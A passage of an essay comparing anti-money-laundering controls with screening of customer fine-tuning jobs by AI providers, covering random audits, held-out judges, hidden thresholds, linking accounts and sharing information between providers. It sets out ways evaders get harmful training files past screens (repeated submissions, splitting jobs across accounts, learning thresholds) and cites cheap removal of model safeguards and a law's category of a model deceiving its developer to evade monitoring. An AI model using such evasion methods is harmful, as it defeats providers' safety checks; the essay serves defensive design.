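Evaders can also leave the channel the screener is watching. In 2009, Caribbean financial centres such as the Cayman Islands began tightening their anti-money-laundering rules. Colella, Maskus and Peri (2026) studied American counties with financial links to these places in *Unintended Consequences of Anti-Money-Laundering Regulations*. *When Offshore Money Comes Home*, RFBerlin's summary of the research, reports that these counties lost 3% of their offshore links and gained 0.6% more local businesses. Nationally, that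 would be about 47,000 extra businesses worth $14 billion, or roughly $300,000 each.

The new businesses had few employees and unusually high revenue per employee, as front companies typically do. The effects were strongest in counties involved in drug trafficking. In CU Boulder's *Research sheds light on unintended consequences of money laundering regulations* (2026), Peri compares the process to squeezing a balloon but calls the evidence indirect. The most exposed counties were on the coasts and in financial centres, and the American recession ended in 2009, so some of the growth may have had other causes. The figures also don't show how much laundering stopped instead of moving.

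Evaders who switch methods can become easier to catch. Launderers often mix criminal cash with the takings of restaurants and other cash businesses. When many of these businesses closed in spring 2020, American banks saw a statistically significant rise in structuring, according to *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024). Apparently, launderers could no longer pass off large deposits as business takings and turned to structuring, which raises more alerts.

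The disruption may also harm honest people. Williams, Slutzky and Villamizar-Villegas (2019) found that bank deposits fell in Colombian municipalities with heavy drug trafficking after new controls in 2008. Banks that depended on those deposits then lent less in places with little or no trafficking.

Catching more launderers also doesn't necessarily reduce the crimes behind the money. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Lee, Fracassi and Roukny) reports that international reviews of countries' rules increased detected laundering cases by 37% but had no measurable effect on fraud, drug trafficking or human trafficking. Fine-tuning providers should be similarly cautious about measuring success by the number of jobs they block.

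### Rules that age

The American rule requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 shows how slowly a rule can change while evaders adapt. Congress passed the law behind it in 1970. By the mid-1980s criminals were splitting deposits to avoid the reports, and Congress outlawed this in 1986. The threshold dates from 1972, and the Treasury has never adjusted it for inflation, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). An equivalent threshold today would be more than $70,000, so the rule now covers many more ordinary transactions.

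Typologies have the same weakness, because they describe laundering that somebody has already found. *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025) argues that detection systems need to evolve with launderers' tactics. Rules for screening fine-tuning jobs may become outdated even faster, because a new base model can respond differently to the same file. A provider should therefore recheck its screen whenever it adds a model, even if evaders haven't changed anything.

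Giving a rule an expiry date is one way to force a review. FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires businesses such as money transmitters in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000. The order ends on 1 March 2027, because such orders last at most 180 days unless FinCEN renews them.

### Published and hidden rules

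Nershi's customers knew the threshold. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023), in *Searching for Smurfs*, looked for the same kind of bunching at Spar Nord, a Danish bank that keeps its alert thresholds secret. They divided transactions into slices by size and calculated

ζ = Σ (*n*ᵢ − *n̂*ᵢ) below the threshold + Σ (*n̂*ᵢ − *n*ᵢ) above it

where *n*ᵢ is the actual share of transactions in slice *i* and *n̂*ᵢ is the share that a smooth curve predicts. A launderer who splits a large payment removes one transaction from above the threshold and adds several below it, so both sums increase.

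The researchers found no sign of this in two kinds of transactions from 2019. When the bank later dropped one of the thresholds, transaction sizes did not change detectably either.

This suggests that launderers did not know the thresholds, but the bank could still have had structuring, because people who split payments without knowing the threshold have no reason to stay just below it. The test could also have missed a small number of launderers who did know. In simulations, it always detected splitting when launderers had split 0.5% of transactions. At 0.1%, it missed the splitting in a dataset of 50,000 transactions and detected it in two of three versions with a dataset of 250,000.

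The two studies support keeping thresholds hidden, although a Danish bank and a cryptocurrency exchange differ in other ways besides secrecy. Employees could also leak hidden thresholds, and Jensen and colleagues cite several cases of bank employees who helped criminals launder money.

A fine-tuning provider could use the same test to check whether its rejection threshold has leaked. If its audits give every job a finely graded score, an unusual number of jobs just below the threshold would suggest that some customers have learned where it is. But if harmful jobs are as rare as 1 in 1,000, the provider would need scores from a great many jobs to detect this pattern.

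Published rules have advantages too. FinCEN states that the terms of its $1,000 order "are not confidential", and it encourages businesses to report customers who try to evade the threshold. When a limit is public, trying to stay below it is evidence of intent. Honest customers also need to know what a provider forbids. A provider could sensibly publish the kinds of harm that lead to rejection but hide the thresholds and test prompts, which is roughly what OpenAI and Microsoft do. It could also run some unannounced tests, since a complete list of its checks would show evaders what it doesn't test.

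*Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, a 2025 paper from the UK AI Security Institute by Davies, Winsor and colleagues, shows that defences that judge training examples or requests one at a time are limited in principle in how well they can prevent misuse. Hiding the settings of per-example screening may delay an evader, but it doesn't remove these limits, so the provider still needs dataset-level audits and behavioural checks.

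### What to tell a rejected customer

American banks must not tip off customers about suspicious activity reports. The ban binds current and former employees and contractors (US Code, 2013). It covers any information that would reveal a report, according to FinCEN's *Disclosure Prohibited*, a guide for money services businesses. A launderer whose payments keep going through therefore learns little about which ones looked suspicious. The secrecy can also protect innocent customers, since these filings are generally "unproven reports of possible violations" (FinCEN, 2010).

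A fine-tuning provider can't copy this rule completely, because a customer will notice if the model never becomes available. Even a bare rejection shows an evader that the job failed the screen. If the provider names the failed categories, the evader can learn the results for up to four categories at Microsoft and up to 13 under the process in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. Microsoft doesn't charge for failed jobs, so an evader can keep trying there and lose little besides time.

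But if harmful jobs are rare, most of the customers who get these messages are honest. They need to know what to fix, and their complaints can help the provider find its own mistakes. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer describes retraining a model with the same settings on a dataset that had passed before. The new model failed the safety tests. A reply reports that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. If the rejection had not mentioned safety tests, the customer would have found the problem much harder to identify.

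The provider should probably tell a customer which category of problem it found but withhold scores, thresholds and test prompts, and limit how often the customer can try again. It could explain the first failure freely and send repeated failures to a human reviewer, who could compare the models from successive attempts. When an honest customer repairs a file, the new model should be less harmful than the old one. If each new file does better in the dataset audit but the models stay just as harmful, the customer may be looking for a way past the screen.

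OpenAI already applies penalties gradually when it screens ordinary requests to GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. The delay gives an honest company time to find the cause, which may be one of its own users.

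### Fixed judges and random audits

Suppose an automated judge, a program that accepts or rejects files, catches 90% of harmful ones. If an evader submits 20 versions of a harmful file and the judge's mistakes are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one version will get through. The 90% detection rate still holds for a harmful file picked at random. But the evader keeps the version that passed, and it may have passed because of a flaw in the judge rather than because it is less harmful.

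The provider can protect itself with a held-out judge, one that has never given the evader feedback. The evader could not use this judge's mistakes to choose which version to keep, so the judge has a better chance of catching that version. However, two judges built on similar language models may miss the same harmful jobs, so the held-out judge should use different evidence. For instance, if the first judge only reads the training file, the held-out judge could test the trained model.

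A second, deeper check on every job can be expensive. Nershi suggests screening cryptocurrency trades at random, with a probability that depends on the size of the trade. This works well against launderers because they usually have to move a lot of money. Someone who makes 1,000 trades, each with a 1% chance of being screened, has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of never being screened.

Random audits work much better against an evader who has to search by trial and error than against one who gets the file right at the first attempt, because an evader who wants a harmful model may need to succeed only once. Suppose the provider randomly picks 10% of all submitted jobs, including those the first judge rejects, and gives them the ten audits and final review that detected about half of harmful jobs. Each harmful job then has about a 5% chance of exposing the evader.

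If a harmful model is worth $5,000 to the evader, losing the account costs $2,000 and each job costs $120, the expected gain depends on how many jobs the search takes:

| Jobs needed | Chance of avoiding detection | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $4,530 |
| 10 | 60% | $1,230 |
| 20 | 36% | −$1,030 |

The calculation assumes the evader stops paying for jobs once caught. With these figures, a search that takes about 15 or more jobs is not worthwhile.

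For 100,000 jobs, the provider would run 10,000 of these audits. At about $11 each, they would cost $110,000, or $1.10 per job submitted. With a false positive rate of 1%, reviewers would also have to handle about 100 false alarms. Auditing every job would cost ten times as much and produce about 1,000 false alarms.

All the figures except the audit results and the job and audit prices are invented, and the example depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that repeating the deep audit helps, which it won't if the audit always misses a certain kind of file. The second is that losing an account is a real penalty, which is true only if the evader can't easily open another one or split the work across several.

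### What evasion costs

A screen that evaders can get past may still do some good if it makes evasion expensive, risky or difficult. Jensen and colleagues point out that each extra transaction has a cost for a launderer, and that the risk generally grows with the number of people involved. Nershi adds that stricter controls increase the expertise and resources needed for evasion, so fewer people are capable of it.

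In fine-tuning, the evader needs a file that passes the screen and still has the desired effect on the provider's model. Testing on a different model is not always enough, because the datasets with the least predictable side effects transfer less well between models. Testing on the provider's own model costs money and exposes the evader to random audits. AI agents will probably reduce the work of evasion, so in the long run a screen that weakens the harmful effect may protect a provider better than one that only makes evasion tedious.

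A provider can measure how much a screen weakens the attacks that get past it by paying testers to get the most harmful model they can through the screen on a fixed budget. Suppose their best model gives misaligned answers 40% of the time without screening but only 10% of the time with it. The screen has removed three-quarters of the effect, even though it didn't detect the final file. A detection rate measured on old examples would not show this benefit, nor would it show that a screen that catches every known example can let an equally harmful new one through.

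Even if an evader gets past the upload screen, the provider can also reduce the value of the harmful model. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), a study of auditing agents, mentions adding safety data during training and checking the model's answers while customers use it.

### The open-weight alternative

The most serious objection to this work is that a determined person can download an open-weight model and train it without any screening. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes an early test in which researchers removed many of the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for less than $0.20. Doing the same to the open-weight Llama-2-Chat was about as easy. The brief concludes that offering fine-tuning makes a closed model nearly as risky as an open one.

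That conclusion can also be an argument for screening. A company that keeps its weights private partly for safety loses much of that benefit if it screens fine-tuning jobs poorly. Screening matters most when the closed model is more capable than any model the evader could download.

At the costs given earlier, an evader who submits a single job to get a $5,000 model expects to gain $4,880 − $7,000*q*. If the evader had no alternative, the provider would need to catch about 70% of such jobs to make the attempt unprofitable. Suppose the evader could instead spend $200 training an open-weight model that would be worth $4,000 to them. They would prefer that option once the provider caught more than about 15% of such jobs. The alternative lets the provider deter evaders with a lower detection rate, but deterring them achieves less because they still get a model worth four-fifths as much to them.

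How much screening achieves therefore depends on how far the closed models that customers can tune are ahead of open-weight ones. The gap may be small at OpenAI, which lists only GPT-4.1 models from April 2025 for supervised fine-tuning. Some open-weight models have probably caught up with those by now. The case for screening is stronger for a newer closed model such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, and it would be stronger still if a company let customers tune its best model. Skill and hardware also matter, since some people who could upload a file to a website would struggle to train a large model themselves.

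The objection doesn't apply to customers who make a model harmful by accident. A clinic whose training file contains careless answers isn't trying to get around a screen, and it would probably have a similar problem with an open-weight model. A provider that catches the mistake protects the clinic and its patients, regardless of what a saboteur could do elsewhere.

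## Linking jobs across accounts and providers

Screening each fine-tuning job separately can miss harm that is spread across several jobs, just as screening each example separately can miss harm that is spread across a dataset. Customers can fine-tune a model that is already fine-tuned, so a series of jobs could produce a harmful model even if each job passes the screen.

Suppose a model complies with 10 of 330 harmful requests, and three successive jobs raise that number to 15, 21 and 26. No step is much larger than one standard error, so a provider that compares each new model with the previous one would probably see nothing wrong. It would have to compare the last model with the original to see the rise from 10 to 26, which is unlikely to occur by chance.

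The same is true of audits before training. Four files of 500 examples might each lean towards a trait by 0.1 standard deviations per example. By the earlier pooling calculation, each file would score 2.2 on average. Pooled, the four would average 4.5, just above the bar of 4.4 for an auditor who searches 10,000 traits.

### Which jobs belong together

Banks add up payments by person, because a launderer can use many accounts. In fine-tuning, the harm comes together in a model, so a provider should first add up all the data that went into each model. The customer and the market matter for other reasons:

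| Unit | What the provider can see at this level | What it must keep or share |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Openly forbidden content | Nothing |
| Job | Patterns across one file | Nothing after the decision |
| Model | Small changes that add up over several jobs | Summaries of earlier files |
| Customer | Repeated attempts after a rejection | Past results, tied to a reliable identity |
| Market | Attempts that move to another provider | Information about customers or files, given to competitors |

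Adding up by model doesn't require the provider to keep every file. If it runs two files of *n*₁ and *n*₂ examples through the same original model and stores their average activations **h**₁ and **h**₂, the average for both files together is

**h** = (*n*₁**h**₁ + *n*₂**h**₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

The provider could audit this combined average after deleting the text. It would still need to protect the stored numbers, since activations can reveal what a file is about.

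Linking accounts to the customer behind them matters most when an evader searches by trial and error. The random audits described earlier have about a 5% chance of exposing the evader on each harmful job, or 64% over 20 jobs from one account. If the evader spreads the 20 jobs evenly over four accounts that the provider can't connect, the chance that audits expose all four is about 0.3%.

Linking jobs across providers would probably achieve less than linking transactions across banks. Money that passes through ten banks can be recombined in an eleventh, but a customer can't merge a model on Google's machines with one on Microsoft's. Uploading half of a harmful file to each company therefore produces two models, each trained on only half of the file. Sharing between providers would mainly catch people who try again with another provider. Open-weight models are an exception if customers can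 download the result of one job and continue training it with another company.

### Identity checks and risk ratings

To add up a customer's activity, a bank has to know who the customer is. Banks verify identities under "know your customer" rules. For a company, they also want to know the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Three companies that each deposit $8,000 look unrelated until the bank learns that they have the same owner.

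Ownership records can be incomplete. Compliance Alliance's *June 2026 Newsletters* (2026), written for American banks, report that the Government Accountability Office has pointed out gaps since the Treasury narrowed the rules on reporting who owns a company.

Banks also give customers risk ratings, which determine how closely they watch each one. The U.S. Treasury wants banks to put more resources into higher-risk customers and fewer into the rest. A rating helps because it picks out a group with a higher base rate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 fine-tuning jobs are harmful, and 60 of the 100 are among the 10,000 jobs that come from new customers. With a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%, the two policies would compare as follows:

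| | Harmful jobs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every job | 56 | 999 |
| Audit new customers' jobs only | 34 | 99 |

The second policy catches 60% as many harmful jobs and raises a tenth as many false alarms. But all of those false alarms flag honest new customers, and the policy misses every harmful job from an established customer.

### Sharing suspicions between banks

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, a counter-terrorism law from 2001, lets registered American banks share information about people and organisations to help identify or report suspected money laundering or terrorist activity. Participation is voluntary, and McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026) explains that the law shields participating banks from liability if they follow the rules.

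In June 2026, FinCEN clarified that banks may also share information about suspected fraud. ICBA's *FinCEN issues updated guidance on fraud-related info sharing* (2026) mentions surveillance video as one example. Banks can share the facts behind their suspicion, but they still can't tell each other that they have filed a suspicious activity report.

A sender at one bank might pay three mules at another. The first bank sees three ordinary payments going out, and the second sees three customers passing money on. If either bank becomes suspicious, it can ask the other and perhaps piece the scheme together, but neither is likely to become suspicious if each half looks normal.

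### Experiments with pooled data

Banks could find such schemes without already suspecting anyone if they searched their payments together. Researchers have mostly had to test this on synthetic data, because legal and privacy limits often prevent banks from sharing real records, as the FCA's *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* notes. The BIS Innovation Hub, part of an international organisation owned by central banks, ran two of these tests.

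The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses at 29 institutions in six countries. It added smurfing and more complex layering schemes, then compared detectors given data from one institution, one country or all six countries. Rules applied by each institution separately found at most 25% of the launderers. A graph neural network, which learns from the links between accounts, found about 80% with data from all six countries.

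Pooling accounts for only part of that improvement. Machine-learning models found more than twice as many launderers as the rules did, apparently even when each institution saw only its own payments, so perhaps half of the gain came from better software. The researchers also chose laundering schemes well suited to showing the benefit of pooling.

*Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, made a cleaner comparison between detection by banks and detection by the payment system. Its synthetic data covered 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks and 308 million payments over a year. The researchers inserted 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types and held back three types from training to test detection of new ones. The banks had much more data on their own customers. The payment system had data on payments between all the banks, but only their time, amount, purpose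 and coded account identifiers. Both used the same kind of machine-learning model, and in every case the model flagged the 1% of accounts with the highest scores.

| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Pooling added five percentage points overall, which the BIS Innovation Hub calls "material, but small". It helped most with schemes that involved many accounts at different banks. Harmful fine-tuning jobs don't usually combine across providers as those schemes do across banks, so Hertha's modest gain is probably a better guide to what pooling would add for fine-tuning than Aurora's large one.

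The banks also had to learn from past cases when to trust the payment system's scores, because simply combining the two sets of scores worked less well. Labelled examples of laundering mattered even more. Without them, the payment system found only 6% of illicit accounts instead of 39%. If fine-tuning providers exchanged warnings, they would likewise need to tell each other which ones turned out to be right.

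### Searching together without revealing customers

Aurora also tested ways to protect customers' data while pooling it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, but encrypting everything made the data too large to handle, even with 70 gigabytes of memory. The researchers instead encrypted the account identifiers and added random noise to the payment data. With these protections, a detector found about 60% of launderers when institutions pooled data within each country and about 75% when they pooled it across borders.

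In a third arrangement, each country pooled its own data and exchanged only model updates with the others, a technique called federated learning. The detector found about 70%. It found slightly fewer when each institution kept its own data and exchanged only model updates.

None of these methods makes customers fully anonymous. Someone with the key can decrypt the identifiers, someone with outside information may be able to identify people despite the noise, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct data from model updates.

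Tian, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions*, proposed a method in which two institutions exchange even less. Suppose a launderer at institution A sends money through mules to an account at institution B. Ten of the mules' payments cross from A to B. Nine reach the launderer's second account, which also receives one unrelated payment from A. Each institution can follow the money on its own side and list the crossing payments connected with each account. The similarity of the launderer's two lists is

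*J* = (payments on both lists) / (payments on either list) = 9/11 ≈ 0.82

To compare lists without exchanging them, both institutions apply the same hash function, which turns each payment into a random-looking number, and keep the smallest number from each list. The chance that two lists have the same smallest number is exactly *J*. The software repeats this with *m* different functions, arranged in groups of *r*, and looks for at least one group in which all the numbers agree. The probability of such a match is

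1 − (1 − *J*ʳ)^(*m*/*r*)

With 400 functions in groups of four, lists with a similarity of 0.4 match about 92% of the time, and lists with a similarity of 0.1 about 1%. Institution A puts its results into a Bloom filter, a compact table that shows whether an item is definitely absent or probably present. Institution B looks up its own results in the table and reveals only those that match.

Tian and colleagues tested a variant of this on real data from the Chinese payment service Alipay and E-Commerce Bank. The data included over 200 million accounts and 300 million transactions before filtering. They checked 100 of the groups the method detected against earlier reports of illegal accounts. In 59 groups, more than half of the accounts were illicit. Another 39 contained at least one illicit account, and the other two were not laundering groups. A single illicit account in a large group is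 weak evidence, so the 59 mostly illicit groups are more informative. The test doesn't show how many laundering groups the method missed.

On two synthetic networks with known launderers, the method found 92% and 97% of them. A simpler method with access to both institutions' payments found 90% and 97%, so keeping the payments private did little to reduce detection on these networks.

Fine-tuning providers could use the same technique to recognise a rejected file when someone uploads it elsewhere. If two files of 1,000 rows each share 800 rows, their similarity is 800/1,200, or 0.67, and a match is almost certain with the settings above. But the method compares only text, so it would miss a file with different text that teaches a model the same thing. It could also flag honest customers who used the same public dataset.

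### What fine-tuning providers do now

Fine-tuning providers have weaker forms of some of the tools banks use. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring a representative of an organisation to show a government-issued ID to get access to some advanced models. This makes it harder to open many accounts, but it verifies the representative rather than the organisation's owners. OpenAI has also decided to accept fine-tuning jobs only from existing customers, whose past behaviour it can examine.

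Terms of use give a provider grounds to close an account. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which also covers the company's fine-tuning service, Tinker, bans uses such as making malicious code, breaking sanctions and removing a model's safeguards. It makes customers responsible for anyone who uses the model through their products. But these rules don't help the company detect who is breaking them, and the policy doesn't mention identity checks.

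The closest thing to section 314(b) is a March 2025 agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Its six members at the time of a May 2026 brief were OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and Anthropic. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), details of security weaknesses and improved safety procedures.

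The agreement doesn't list customers' harmful fine-tuning jobs as a category, but it seems broad enough to cover them, since its examples include poisoned training data and information about attackers. The members also limit what recipients may do with shared information, and the Frontier Model Forum says its arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

The agreement differs from section 314(b) in two ways that could discourage members from naming customers. It is a contract, so it can't give companies the protection from lawsuits that Congress gave banks. It also leaves out providers that aren't members, such as Thinking Machines Lab, although the forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies.

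There is no public sign of a shared register of rejected fine-tuning customers or files.

### Reports to the government

American banks must report suspicions to FinCEN whether or not they tell other banks. Two state laws require AI companies to report "critical safety incidents", but these laws would rarely cover a harmful fine-tuning job.

State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of incident:

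1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
2. a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

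A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same definitions. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, where the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover only frontier models, which took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. For a fine-tuned version of such a model, the rules would probably apply as follows:

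| Event | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| A screen stops a harmful job | Almost certainly not |
| A tuned model gives bad medical advice and one patient dies | Unclear |
| A tuned model gives expert help with a biological weapon that kills 100 people | Yes |

The middle case depends largely on whether the customer made an "unauthorised" change to the weights. The provider allowed the customer to train the model, but perhaps not in a way that breaks its terms of use, and the law doesn't settle whether such a change is unauthorised.

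A bank must report a suspicion even if nobody has proved a crime, while these laws mostly require a report only after someone has been hurt. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach". The Frontier Model Forum would keep the sharing of near misses voluntary, partly because broad reporting duties could produce so many reports that serious cases are missed. Banks' experience with low-value reports supports that concern. But if providers share nothing about the jobs they stop, each has to discover new kinds of harmful file for itself.

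New York's law has a beneficial ownership rule that requires a large private AI developer to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. But neither law requires developers to find out who owns their customers.

### Privacy and exclusion

A training file reveals much more than a payment record does. A file of support tickets may contain customers' names and complaints, and a clinic's file may describe its patients. Even a file without personal data can show a competitor how a company prices its products or handles disputes. Providers also compete, so a provider that tells a rival which customers it has rejected could reveal part of its customer list.

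Hertha suggests that providers could start by sharing very little, since the payment system's scores helped even though the system had no names or addresses. Within one company, a record of each model's past jobs and audit scores may be enough. Between companies, descriptions of harmful patterns are safer to share than files, and hashes of confirmed harmful files are safer to share than customers' names. Hashes aren't completely private, because anyone who already has a copy of a file can check whether its hash is on the shared list.

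Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful. At a false positive rate of 1%, a provider that shared every alarm from 100,000 jobs could put about 1,000 honest jobs on a list that other companies use. A customer wrongly rejected by one provider can normally try another, but a shared list could shut them out of the whole market. Providers should therefore share only cases that a person has confirmed, delete those records after a fixed time, and give customers a way to appeal.

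Small and foreign customers are likely to suffer most from stricter checks. A new company has no history, and a provider may not be able to verify documents from every country. The auditing agent raised some of its false alarms over a harmless file in Kashmiri, so users of less common languages may also face more suspicion. Like banks, the provider may drop small customers when checking them costs more than they bring in. One alternative is to let unverified customers tune smaller models and require identity checks only for the most capable ones.
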